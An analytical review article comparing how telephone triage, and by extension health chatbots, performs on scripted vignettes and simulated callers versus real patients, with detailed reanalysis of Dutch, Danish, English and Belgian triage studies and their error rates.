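# Can standardised triage cases predict how chatbots triage real patients? Evidence from telephone triage

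## Telephone triage, triage chatbots and the ways they are tested

Telephone triage means deciding over the phone how urgently a person needs medical care and who should provide it. Health services in many countries run triage lines, often for when general practices are closed, and studies of these lines go back to the 1970s. People now ask chatbots for the same advice. Researchers test the chatbots mostly on vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients with a right answer fixed in advance, and readers tend to take the resulting error rate as an estimate of the error rate for real users.

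Researchers have already tested telephone triage with written cases, with actors as callers and with real callers, and the methods have given different results. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017), an overview of ten systematic reviews, cites one review in which studies with simulated patients reported inadequate advice, while studies with real patients found that most received appropriate advice.

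### What happens in a triage call

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a national study of Dutch out-of-hours centres, divides a call into two phases. The person who answers gathers information, then decides how urgent the problem is and what care it needs. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) describe the Dutch procedure in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*. A nurse begins with a compulsory check of airway, breathing, circulation and disability (roughly, whether the brain is working normally), and sends an ambulance at once if the patient's life is in danger. Otherwise the nurse opens the Netherlands Triage Standard program and picks one of 56 main complaints. Each complaint leads to an ordered set of questions, and the program generates an urgency level from the answers. U0 and U1 mean an ambulance, U2 a doctor within an hour,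 U3 within three hours, U4 within a day, and U5 advice with no time limit.

The nurse can raise or lower the urgency level that the program assigns, often after consulting the supervising doctor, and did so in 42.6% of the calls that Erkelens and colleagues examined. Nurses also use judgement earlier, when they choose which complaint to enter. All the callers in the study reported symptoms that could mean a stroke, yet nurses filed some of them under dizziness, headache or odd behaviour, each of which brings up different questions. In about three-quarters of the calls, someone other than the patient had rung, so the nurse was relying on a second-hand account.

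In England, the national line NHS 111 triages over 50,000 calls a day (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*). Call handlers without clinical training take the calls and follow software called NHS Pathways, which is not meant to reach a diagnosis. As *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains, the questions continue until the handler reaches a symptom that cannot safely be excluded, and that symptom determines the type of service and the time frame. About 24% of calls go directly to emergency care, 8% go to a general practice, dentist or pharmacy, and 15% end in advice on self-care. Most of the rest go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings back and triages the patient again.

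Nurses on Australia's healthdirect line use software with about 400 guidelines (*Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*). In Israel, paediatricians staff one telephone triage service (Haimi, 2026, *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare*).

### The chatbot in the same role

Somebody who asks a chatbot "do I need to be seen?" wants what a triage line provides, but gets the software's answer without a clinician in between. In May 2026, Hua, Na and Ayubcha told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do (*CARE-Bench*, 2026). The reply told the user to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of a long list of signs. It then went through common harmless causes and ended with several questions. Much of this advice is conditional, meaning that its urgency depends on something still unknown.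 A nurse would have asked the questions first and then named one level of care. Here the user has to do the last step of triage alone, by checking themselves against the list, possibly while still dizzy.

Many people use chatbots for health questions, and the number is growing. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the reason closest to triage. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI monthly for health information in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, reports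 that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from the 230 million the company reported in January.

That count also includes conversations about lab results, exercise plans and preparation for appointments, so it is a poor measure of how many people are deciding whether to seek care. It covers ChatGPT as a whole, not ChatGPT Health, the separate product that OpenAI opened to a limited group in January. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for a test of ChatGPT Health, gives about 40 million as that product's number of daily users, but OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives the number for ChatGPT in general. Among people who had access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it.

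Explicit requests for triage may be rare. In the patient–AI conversation logs used in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only about 4% of messages asked whether, when or where to see a doctor, while two-thirds asked about symptoms. But a reply to a symptom question usually suggests how urgent the problem is, as the dizziness example shows, even if it doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Chatbots therefore triage many people who never asked for it. Most of the logged conversations (81.5%) also had only one turn, which leaves no room for the questions and answers that make up much of a nurse's call.

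### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 people contact a service and 100 of them need urgent care. The numbers are invented.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to urgent care | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Advised to wait or stay at home | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people needing urgent care whom the service sends to urgent care, in this example 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not needing urgent care whom the service does not send there, 720 of 900, or 80%. The service under-triaged 20 people, advising less urgent care than they needed, and over-triaged 180, advising more urgent care than they needed. It could easily raise its sensitivity by sending more people to urgent care, but if it sent all 1,000, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero.

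A rate of under-triage is hard to interpret without its denominator. The 20 under-triaged people in the table are 20% of those who needed urgent care but 2% of everyone who got in touch, and published studies report both kinds of figure. In the English data of Sexton and colleagues, the same group of possibly under-triaged patients makes up 1.5% of all calls and 18.6% of calls followed by a hospital admission.

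Real triage scales have more than two levels, so researchers also have to decide where "urgent" begins. Erkelens and colleagues accepted U3, help within three hours, as adequate for a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood supply to the brain), but not for a major stroke. A different threshold would have changed the sensitivity even if the nurses had made the same decisions.

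### Five designs, from paper to hospital records

Vignettes give the researcher the most control. Every triager assesses the same cases, and the researcher can include as many rare emergencies as the test requires. The correct urgency comes from a reference standard, meaning whatever a study uses to determine the right answer. For vignettes, this is usually a panel of experts. *Aspects of triage for infants* summarises a Dutch study in which 116 triagers assessed 40 fictional cases of sick children. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tests chatbots with vignettes. Its test messages avoid clinical language and end by asking whether the person needs medical help and how urgently, and the chatbot has to answer with a label from a fixed list.

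A vignette leaves out the first phase of the call, because its writer has already decided which facts matter and written them down. On a real call, a frightened parent might forget to mention a stiff neck. Hua and colleagues restore part of this phase by releasing the patient's story in up to three instalments and scoring the model's reply to each, but the next instalment is the same whatever the model asked.

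In an announced simulated call, an actor plays the caller and gives out facts only when the triager asks for them. The triager knows that the patient is not real. The University of Washington (2022) trains students this way. A student playing the nurse phones the "parent" of an 11-month-old girl with a rash and a fever and works through a protocol for rashes. The script still fixes the patient and the right answer, though two actors may play it differently. These calls don't show how triagers ordinarily behave, because people who know they are being assessed may ask more questions than they would at the end of a night shift. The equivalent in chatbot testing is a simulated user, as in *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing health chatbots on WhatsApp. Its simulations have to allow for users who wander off the subject, repeat misinformation from social media or cannot follow the advice because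 of food prices.

An incognito simulated caller rings the service like any other patient, and the nurse does not know. The researcher keeps the script and now observes ordinary work. The design also allows a check on how the nurse reached the answer. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* makes the case for this: a triager may arrive at an acceptable urgency by chance, and a study that looks only at the outcome would never notice. But the caller is still not ill. No later diagnosis can show whether the panel was right, and each call occupies a line that a patient might need, which limits the numbers. (For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to type scripted messages into the public product from an ordinary account.)

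Vignettes and simulated callers are both scripted cases. An audit of recorded calls instead uses real patients, in the proportions in which they actually ring. Assessors listen to the recordings and judge the questions, the advice or both. They cannot vary the details of a call or recover a fact that the nurse never asked for. Even the advice can be uncertain. In around 20% of the Dutch stroke calls, the nurse had plainly departed from the program's urgency level without entering a new one, for instance by promising an ambulance while the screen still showed U3, and three experienced doctors had to work out the final level. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies this approach to AI, using real ChatGPT conversations from users in four countries of the Global South.

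Following callers to their later outcomes partly removes the need to guess what was wrong with them. Sexton and colleagues linked 98,946 calls to hospital records and looked for emergency visits and admissions within 24 hours. Erkelens and colleagues obtained final diagnoses from the patients' own doctors, and ended with 1,269 patients from an initial sample of 2,209 calls. But the advice callers receive affects these outcomes. A caller whom the nurse sends to the emergency department is more likely to go there, whether or not the visit is necessary. Other callers ignore the advice. One review that Lake and colleagues summarise found median compliance of 75% with advice to seek urgent care and 77% with advice to self-care. Admission is a better sign of need than attendance, but it is still imprecise, since 59% of the admitted patients in the English study went home within a day. Conversations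 with a general chatbot also normally include no patient number that researchers could use to look up the user's outcome.

### What a test is for

Researchers use these designs to rank systems, find faults or estimate how often real users get wrong advice. Evidence that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Ranking systems requires testing them all on the same cases. The cases can be quite artificial, as long as the artificiality helps or hurts every system equally. This condition can fail. If the vignettes supply every fact, a chatbot that is good at getting details from vague patients gains no advantage from that skill, and may rank below one that would do worse in practice.

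Testers looking for faults do not need a representative sample. One clear case is enough to show that a system can advise a person with a dangerous condition to wait, so testers do well to choose the cases most likely to make it fail. For example, in the Mount Sinai team's asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. That finding holds however rare such patients are. But because such cases are chosen to provoke failures, the share that fail does not measure how often users encounter one.

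Estimating a chatbot's error rate among real users is the most demanding use of a test. It means using the share of scripted emergencies that the chatbot under-triages to predict the share it will under-triage among emergencies that real people bring to it, and doing the same for over-triage. The test result is a sound guide if the test has the same case mix as real use (the same proportions of conditions and urgency levels), users supply the facts that the script supplies, the scored answer is the one a user would take away, the reference standard reflects real need, and the system behaves the same under test as at other times. If any of these conditions is not met, the test error rate can be higher or lower than the real one. The effects of two unmet conditions can also cancel out, so a test may give the right rate for one chatbot by luck and the wrong rate for another.

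## Simulated callers and real callers: what studies of telephone triage found

The systematic review *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared results for simulated and real callers.

The reviewers searched the medical databases PubMed and EMBASE for studies published up to March 2010. A study qualified if it concerned care outside office hours, dealt with patients reporting a complaint for the first time, and measured safety or harm. They excluded studies of phone lines for a single problem, such as poison centres, and papers not in English. This left 34 studies published between 1989 and 2009, 12 of them American and eight British. Twenty-three measured how often triage was safe, 13 with real patients and ten with simulated callers. The other 11 covered only adverse events, such as deaths and unplanned hospital admissions.

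Huibers and colleagues called triage unsafe if it could harm the patient through under-triage, so over-triage counted as safe. They averaged the results within each group, giving larger studies more weight.

| Contacts | Studies | Safe on average | 95% confidence interval | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unselected | 10 | 97% | 96.5–97.4% | 98% |
| Real, highly urgent | 5 | 89% | 86.7–90.2% | 93% |
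| Simulated, high-risk | 10 | 46% | 42.7–49.8% | none removed |

The outlier among the unselected contacts was a study of calls that staff had not passed on to a physician for confirmation, half of which were unsafe. Among the highly urgent contacts, it was a study of 245 contacts by Fourny and colleagues. The text of the review says 70% of these were unsafe, but that must be an error. An average of 89% safe across all 1,266 highly urgent contacts means that roughly 1,120 were safe. If only 30% of Fourny's were safe, about 1,050 of the other 1,021 would have to be safe. If 70% were safe, the figures are consistent, and excluding the study raises the average to 93%, as the review reports. So even the worst result for urgent real patients was well above the average for simulated ones.

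The simulated studies ranged from 9% to 100% safe, so the overall figure of 46% is a poor guide to any particular service. Its narrow confidence interval probably accounts for the number of calls but not for the disagreement between studies. The intervals for real patients are about as wide as they would be if all the contacts came from one large sample, and the interval for simulated callers was presumably calculated the same way.

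### Why the averages are so far apart

It would be a mistake to compare the 46% with the 97%. The higher figure covers everyone who rang, and most callers do not have an urgent problem, so there is little room to under-triage them. The simulated callers all had problems that needed direct referral. The 89% is a better comparison, though it still leaves a large gap: 11 unsafe contacts in every 100 against 54. (The discussion section of the review gives "about 10%" as the unsafe share for real patients in general, which is the figure for the highly urgent ones.)

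Huibers and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Simulated cases concentrate on high-risk problems, and their writers design them to have a clear right decision. Because that decision is fixed beforehand, any departure from it is easy to detect. Real calls are less clear-cut, and an expert who reviews one afterwards may find a range of decisions defensible. The patient's condition may also have changed by then. Many problems that seemed very urgent on the phone turn out to be less so, which can make a low estimate of urgency look right in hindsight.

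All of these reasons would make triage look worse with simulated callers or better with real ones, but they don't show which figure is more accurate. Huibers and colleagues lean towards the studies of real patients, because simulated callers present only a few, possibly complex cases. But they also say a simulated caller's report may be more valid than information from a real patient's medical record, because the measurement is more objective.

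They also warn that they divided the studies into real and simulated only after collecting them, and that the two groups differ in the cases presented, the measure of safety and the denominator. They obtained some of the percentages by interpreting results that the original papers had reported in another form. The people answering the phone differed too. Six of the ten simulated studies took place in emergency departments and urgent care, and only the three most recent in out-of-hours primary care. Fourny's study, which used real callers, was about ambulance dispatchers. There were too few studies to separate the effect of using actors from the effects of setting and profession.

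Even among studies of real calls, safety results depend heavily on the measure used. In one study in the review, St George and colleagues found risk incidents in 0.023% of all calls to a nurse line. In another, Killip and colleagues judged that 22% of calls to an out-of-hours service could have threatened patient safety, and that 3% involved errors with potentially serious consequences. The 22% figure is nearly a thousand times the 0.023% figure, but it counts errors that might have led to an incident rather than incidents themselves.

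Real patients can also make up for bad advice. Huibers and colleagues point out that people who feel unsafe after a call may seek help again, and that most conditions worsen slowly enough to leave time for this. A study of callers' eventual outcomes will therefore miss some of the errors that patients corrected themselves. A simulated call ends with the nurse's advice, so any error in it goes uncorrected.

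Later authors have sometimes read more into the review than it can support. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* gives the 46% as the result for "high-risk groups" without mentioning that the patients were simulated. Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors*, do mention simulated patients, but they combine the three averages into a range from 46% to 97%, which a reader could easily mistake for the difference between bad services and good ones.

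In the review's comparison, the scripted cases were presented by people who talked to the triager by telephone, not as written vignettes. Many of the judgements about real patients did not come from recordings. The review therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that services did much worse with high-risk simulated callers than with urgent real patients, in studies that also differed in other ways. It does not estimate how scores on written cases, the usual test for a chatbot, relate to performance with real patients.

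### Written cases, incognito callers and recorded calls

Nurses can do quite well on written cases. Hansen and Hunskaar (2011), in *Telephone triage by nurses in primary care out-of-hours services in Norway*, gave 20 written scenarios, validated by an expert group, to 83 nurses from seven out-of-hours districts. The nurses sorted them into the three levels of the Norwegian system, and classified 82% of the acute scenarios correctly, 74% of the urgent ones and 81% of the non-urgent ones. Acute is the highest level, so the 18% of acute scenarios they misclassified were all under-triaged.

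Three months later, 18 of the nurses assessed the same scenarios again. Their agreement with their own earlier answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This is usually considered good, but the nurses still quite often chose a different level for the same written case. Part of the error rate on written cases therefore comes from inconsistency, not from actors, callers or missing information. Work experience made no difference to the nurses' accuracy, though the clinics differed significantly.

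The result also depends on which scenarios the researcher picks. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* compares nurses with experts on 15 scenarios, each reduced to whether to send an emergency response. The share of nurses who agreed with the experts was very low for one scenario and very high for four others. Leaving out a few hard scenarios would have made the same nurses look considerably safer.

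In late 2003, five actors phoned four Dutch general practitioner cooperatives, which provide care outside office hours, for a study by Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2007), *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives*. The researchers wrote 20 cases, four for each actor. A panel of seven general practitioners set the urgency of each case beforehand on a four-level scale, and at least six had to agree. The 118 nurses had consented to take part and knew what the study was about, but not which callers were actors. At the end of the call, or just before the nurse took action, the actor revealed their identity and asked how urgent the nurse thought the case was. The study therefore scored the nurses' stated opinions, which may not have matched the care they would have arranged.

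The nurses chose the right level in 69% of 352 calls, too low a level in 19% and too high a level in 12.5%. Of the 83 calls about cases in the two most urgent levels, the nurses placed 63 in those levels, a sensitivity of 76%. Specificity was 95%. All but four of the 110 wrong answers were only one level out, but on this scale one level can be the difference between a doctor's visit within an hour and an assessment within two hours.

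Giesen's study and *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, in which incognito callers rang 17 Dutch centres, are two of the three most recent studies in Huibers's simulated group. Giesen's study found a sensitivity of 76%, which is 30 points above the group's average of 46% and only 13 points below the 89% for urgent real patients. It is also closer to the Norwegian result on paper cases than to the group's average. The countries, cases and scales differ, so these comparisons are imperfect, but they suggest that the use of actors cannot account for the whole gap in the review.

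The most detailed evidence on real calls comes from Denmark. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) randomly selected 1,294 recordings from two out-of-hours services in November and December 2016. General practitioners answered the phone in one service, while the other used nurses, who had to use decision-support software, and physicians from various specialities. One of 24 physicians who did telephone triage themselves assessed each call, with beeps covering anything that revealed the triager's profession, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage. The main results leave out the mild errors, where the urgency could have been "somewhat higher" or "somewhat lower".

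| Share of all calls | General practitioners | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, moderate or severe | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Under-triage, including mild | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Over-triage, moderate or severe | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Over-triage, including mild | 11% | 23% | 20% |

Counting mild errors more than doubles every rate of under-triage, though the calls and the assessors stay the same. Graversen and colleagues describe the larger rates as in line with those from controlled settings, which range from 12% to 41%, although the nurses' 10.3% is a little below that range. Counting mild errors also changes the apparent gap between simulated and real calls. The Dutch nurses underestimated urgency in 19% of calls from actors, which is about five times the Danish nurses' rate without mild errors (3.7%) but less than twice their rate with them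 (10.3%). The larger Danish rate is arguably the right one to compare with the Dutch result, because a study that scores each case against a fixed level counts every small deviation as an error.

There are reasons to be careful with that larger figure. When the same team tested their rating tool, assessors agreed satisfactorily only on whether an error was at least moderate, not on the full seven-point scale. The Dutch cases also included more emergencies than the cooperatives would normally see. The Danish assessors rated triagers of their own profession somewhat more favourably, and the panel included no nurses, so the nurse triagers could not benefit from this.

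The recordings do not represent all callers either. Graversen and colleagues left out calls in which language problems made triage difficult, calls from someone who was not with the patient, calls with poor sound and calls from people who rang very often. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing professions, but they leave out callers such as a worried father on his way to fetch a sick child from day care. His call is probably harder to triage than most, so the rate for all callers may well be higher.

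Another item on the Danish rating form covers whether the triager spotted signs that could be critical or life-threatening and acted on them. Assessors found it applicable in between a quarter and a third of calls. Among those, they rated the handling as poor in 37% of the nurses' calls, 43% of the general practitioners' and 55% of the other physicians'. These figures are far above the rates of under-triage and not far from the 54% of simulated calls that were unsafe in Huibers's review. However, they are not rates of under-triage among urgent patients, because the item covers how the triager handled the call as well as the decision. Assessors who saw no danger could also mark the item as not applicable, which may have left too many problem calls among those they rated. Still, the figures suggest that triagers often handle warning signs badly, and that overall rates of under-triage stay low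 partly because most callers are not in danger.

A study of urgent real patients could test this directly. Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) partly did this in *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, using 405 recorded calls that they classed as high-risk. The assessors found moderate or severe under-triage in 7.9% of these calls, compared with about 5.5% of 806 randomly selected calls from the earlier study (excluding those the other physicians had answered). Among the high-risk calls, the rate at night was 13.2%, roughly double the rate in the day and evening.

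But "high-risk" in this study meant abdominal pain in a patient aged 30 or over. The team chose abdominal pain because it can be the first sign of a ruptured artery or a heart attack, although it far more often has a less serious cause. They accept that the age limit may have been too low and let in many low-risk patients. Huibers's simulated callers, by contrast, all had scripts that described an urgent problem. The 7.9% for real callers should therefore not be compared directly with the 54% for simulated ones, because many of the real patients may not have had an emergency.

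### Reviews since 2011

More recent reviews have added many studies of real callers but have not produced a new average to compare with the 46%. One obstacle is that researchers disagree on what to measure. Poots and colleagues reviewed 96 articles from the 20 years up to April 2022 and found that few defined safety. Most measured whether the advice was appropriate, while others used hospital admissions within seven days, callers' satisfaction or a reaction-time test for the nurses. Few used data on incidents or near misses.

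The time allowed for an outcome also varies. *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), an evidence review for Ireland's Health Research Board, reports accuracy separately for studies that compared the triage decision with a face-to-face assessment within six hours, one day, two days, three days and seven days. Other studies used the final diagnosis, serious adverse events or a validated rating tool. The window affects the result, because a patient who was only mildly ill when they rang may be in hospital by the end of the week. With a seven-day window, that call can count as under-triage even if the nurse's advice was right when it was given.

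Haimi's review, the most recent of these, covers work published up to 2024 and concludes that nurse-led triage can be safe, particularly with decision-support software. The best evidence for this is that several systematic reviews found no increase in deaths, hospital admissions or referrals to emergency departments. Haimi considered the studies too varied to pool, did not formally grade their quality, and did not separate those with scripted patients from those with real ones. The conclusion is also compatible with a high error rate on urgent calls, because if such calls are rare and many patients seek help again, the errors could have no visible effect on a service's overall mortality.

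Two other reviews give only indirect evidence about accuracy. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies, most of them qualitative. Operators and callers said that long queues push operators to talk faster and decide on little information, but the review does not measure how often the decisions were wrong. Evidence Aid's *Telephone-based digital triage for urgent care*, a summary of a review of 31 studies, reports that use of health services mostly fell or stayed the same after triage, and that evidence on clinical outcomes was lacking. Sexton and colleagues have since filled part of that gap for real callers by analysing the linked English records.

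No comparable evidence has been added for simulated callers. The 46% figure still comes from ten studies, all published by 2009, and Huibers and colleagues already described the research on triage safety as relatively old in their 2011 review.

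## Protocols tested first on scripted cases and then on real patients

The review by Huibers and colleagues compared simulated callers at some services with real callers at others, so differences between the services may explain part of the gap. Researchers in Belgium have tested two telephone protocols, SALOMON and 1733, on both scripted callers and real patients, which allows a closer comparison.

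### SALOMON: actors and night calls

SALOMON is a French-language protocol for people in the Liège area who phone a general practitioner at night. A nurse chooses one of about 50 flowcharts to match the main complaint and follows it to one of four levels. At level 1 the nurse sends an ambulance, and at level 2 tells the patient to go to an emergency department. Level 3 means a home visit from the doctor on duty, and level 4 means an appointment during office hours.

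In *Triage for out-of-hours primary care calls* (Brasseur, Servotte and colleagues, 2019), two amateur actors tested the SALOMON protocol by phoning ten nurses with 130 scenarios. Three emergency physicians and two general practitioners had written the scenarios from real cases and decided on the right flowchart and triage level for each. The nurses took all 130 calls just after their training, and again after using SALOMON with real patients for three to six months. They chose the right level in 93.4% of calls the first time and 98.5% the second. With levels 1 and 2 counted as urgent, sensitivity and specificity were both 97% the first time and 99% the second.

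The conditions favoured accurate triage. The doctors wrote the scenarios to cover SALOMON's flowcharts, so every caller had a problem that the protocol provided for. The nurses were highly motivated volunteers. The experts set the correct flowchart as well as the correct triage level, so the test mainly shows whether nurses applied SALOMON as the experts intended. A nurse who faithfully followed a bad flowchart could still have scored well. The median call lasted only 41 seconds in the first round and 33 in the second. Brasseur and colleagues accept that the nurses may have recognised the calls, and suggest that this helped to shorten them. Recognising the calls could also explain some of the gain in accuracy.

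In *Reliability and validity of an original nurse telephone triage tool*, Brasseur, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) analysed 10,207 real calls that nurses triaged with SALOMON between 2011 and 2016. They report a specificity of 98.3%, about the same as with the actors, but a sensitivity of only 76.6%. At face value, nurses missed 23 in every 100 real emergencies, compared with at most three in every 100 scripted ones.

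Most of that fall probably comes from the way the researchers followed up the patients. The study counted a call as under-triaged when the nurse sent the patient to primary care and the general practitioner then sent them on to an emergency department. The general practitioners reported back on their patients, so the calculation includes all 6,637 calls that nurses had sent to primary care. Nurses sent another 3,570 patients to an emergency department, but the researchers had data only on the 778 who went to the two departments of their own university hospital. The calculation leaves out the other 2,792, who went to other hospitals.

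| Nurse's decision | Needed an emergency department | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, outcome known | 665 | 113 | 778 |
| Emergency department, outcome unknown | ? | ? | 2,792 |
| Primary care | 203 | 6,434 | 6,637 |

The published sensitivity is 665 ÷ (665 + 203), or 76.6%. It includes every emergency that the study recorded the nurses as missing, but little more than a fifth of the patients they sent to emergency departments. It is therefore too low unless none of the other 2,792 patients they sent needed to go. The published specificity, 6,434 ÷ (6,434 + 113), leaves out most of the unnecessary referrals, so it is too high unless all 2,792 needed to go. The two published rates therefore cannot both be right for the whole service.

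A rough correction is possible, though Brasseur and colleagues did not make one. If the 2,792 patients needed an emergency department as often as the 778 did (85.5%), then about 3,051 of the 3,570 referrals were necessary and 519 were not. Sensitivity would then be 3,051 ÷ (3,051 + 203), or about 94%, and specificity 6,434 ÷ (6,434 + 519), or about 93%.

The assumption is plausible but probably not exactly right. The two groups had almost the same share of level 1 calls, but 14.8% of the patients at the other hospitals were children, against 7.6% at the university hospital, and the nurses over-triaged children more often than adults. Applying separate rates to children and adults lowers the estimated specificity by about one percentage point and hardly changes the sensitivity. Even if the assumption were badly wrong and only half of the 2,792 needed an emergency department, sensitivity would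 still be 91%, though specificity would fall to 81%.

The published result for children shows how large the distortion can be. Brasseur and colleagues give a sensitivity of 56.9% for patients under 16, which would mean that the nurses missed more than four in ten children who needed an emergency department. But the nurses sent 472 children to emergency departments, and the researchers knew the outcomes of only about 59, of whom 29 needed to be there. The published rate implies that about 22 of the 1,038 children in primary care also needed an emergency department. If the other children at emergency departments were like the 59, sensitivity was about 91%. With so few children followed up this is only a rough estimate, but it is a better guide than 56.9%. (The paper also prints a table of counts for children. It must contain an error, since it adds up to 1,979 children and the nurses triaged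 only 1,510.)

Epidemiologists call this verification bias, which occurs when the decision being assessed affects whether researchers learn a patient's true condition. Of the patients sent to primary care, 3.1% turned out to need an emergency department, and the bias does not affect that percentage because it does not depend on what happened at the other hospitals. The bias does affect sensitivity, which combines patients from both groups and is accurate only if they are in the right proportions. Sexton and colleagues avoided the problem in England by using routine hospital data for callers at all levels of urgency. It could easily arise in research on chatbots. If a hospital asked its own emergency patients what a chatbot had advised, it would miss users who went elsewhere or stayed at home.

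Even the corrected figures are not directly comparable with those from the actors, because the two studies defined the right answer differently. In the study of real calls, a patient at the emergency department counted as needing to be there if the staff did at least three diagnostic tests, gave at least one treatment such as intravenous drugs or stitches, or admitted the patient. Only 51% were admitted. Under this definition, a nurse could be correct in sending a patient who needs stitches either to the emergency department or to a general practitioner who puts them in. Some errors will be missed when either decision counts as correct, so the true rates may be lower than 94% and 93%.

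Unlike the actors, 2,235 of the 13,387 real callers refused to let the nurse triage them and went straight through to the doctor on duty. The study leaves them out, and nobody knows how well SALOMON would have worked for them.

With these reservations, SALOMON's sensitivity was 97% to 99% with actors and perhaps 94% with real callers. Its specificity also fell by a few points, although the published figures show almost no change. The protocol did better in the scripted test than in real use, but the difference was much smaller than it appears from the two abstracts.

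### The 1733 guideline: simulated callers and people in waiting rooms

In July 2019 a national guideline, named 1733 after its telephone number, replaced SALOMON. Operators at emergency dispatch centres use it, and most of them have no medical background. A working group of doctors and dispatch staff developed it from an older, unvalidated guideline for sending ambulances. It has 40 protocols and six levels. U1 to U3 stand for three kinds of ambulance, U4 for a general practitioner within an hour, U5 for one within 12 hours, and U6 for ordinary care during office hours.

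In *Performance of a new guideline for telephone triage in out-of-hours services* (Morreel, Philips and colleagues, 2020), three general practitioners played ten patients over the phone to operators at one dispatch centre. The operators knew it was a test and had received half a day's training. Thirteen took part, but the researchers excluded one who, according to their supervisor, was giving wrong answers on purpose. The remaining 12 chose the right level in 35% of the calls, too high a level in 39% and too low a level in 26%.

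The operators were much better at choosing a protocol. In 69% of calls they picked the one that the working group considered most appropriate, and in another 28% they picked an acceptable alternative. They mostly went wrong when using the protocol to choose a level. Morreel and colleagues partly blamed the guideline, which contained confusing combinations of "and", "or" and "not", and could give the same patient different levels under different protocols. One of the ten patients was a man with chemical burns on his forearms. The working group had expected operators to use the protocol for arms and legs, but all of them used the one for exposure to chemicals and none arrived at the expected level, perhaps more because of the guideline than because of the operators.

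The test on real patients took place first, in October and November 2016, but was published later. *Ill during the weekend* (Morreel, 2022), a doctoral thesis, describes both studies in full. Students approached people who had walked into three emergency departments and two general practitioner cooperatives, and asked them to phone an operator while they waited. The operator knew the call was for a study and chose a triage level, but the patient never heard the advice. After seeing the patient, the doctor recorded whether the emergency department or the cooperative was the right place for the problem.

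The study's abstract, in *How accurate is telephone triage in out-of-hours care?* (2022), reports that the operators were right in 71% of cases, underestimated the urgency in 12% and overestimated it in 17%. But the counts in the thesis show that under-triage was more common than over-triage. Of 1,029 patients with a doctor's opinion, the operators sent 713 (69%) to the right place. They sent 194 (19%) to a general practitioner when the doctor preferred the emergency department, and made the opposite error with 122 (12%). The published abstract and the version in the thesis both seem to have swapped the two rates. According to the thesis version, the team has submitted a correction. Brasseur and colleagues, who compare 1733 with SALOMON, also cite the higher rate as under-triage.

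The study's use of "sensitivity" can also mislead. The published 82% is the share of patients suitable for a general practitioner whom the operators sent to one. Sensitivity in the usual sense, calculated from the counts, is 47%.

| Where the patient was waiting | Needed the emergency department | Sent there by the operator | Suitable for a general practitioner | Sent to one by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
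| Emergency department | 335 | 162 (48%) | 267 | 179 (67%) |
| General practitioner cooperative | 33 | 12 (36%) | 394 | 360 (91%) |
| Both | 368 | 174 (47%) | 661 | 539 (82%) |

The operators were right for 69% of real patients and 35% of simulated ones, but these figures are not directly comparable. The operators had to find the right one of six levels for the simulated patients, while for the real patients the researchers checked only whether they had chosen the right one of two places. Most of the wrong answers in the simulation were only one level out, and many of these would not have changed where the patient went.

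Morreel and colleagues also report the simulation results with just two categories: U1 or U2, and everything else. Graded this way, the operators got 97 of 119 answers right (82%), compared with 69% with real patients. The scripted test therefore looks either much harder than real triage or somewhat easier, depending on how many categories the researcher uses to grade the same answers.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for comparing the two studies. With two categories, the operators' sensitivity was 42% for simulated patients and 47% for real ones, and their specificity was 92% and 82%. The studies divide the categories slightly differently, because U3 also means an ambulance. None of the ten simulated patients belonged in U3, so counting it as urgent could only raise the simulated sensitivity and lower the specificity, which might narrow or reverse the differences between the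 studies. The 42% also comes from only 24 answers about two patients, one with severe abdominal pain and the other a baby with heat stroke, so chance could have moved it by 20 points in either direction. In both studies, the operators missed about half of the patients who needed the higher level of care, but the results are too imprecise to show whether the simulation was the harder test.

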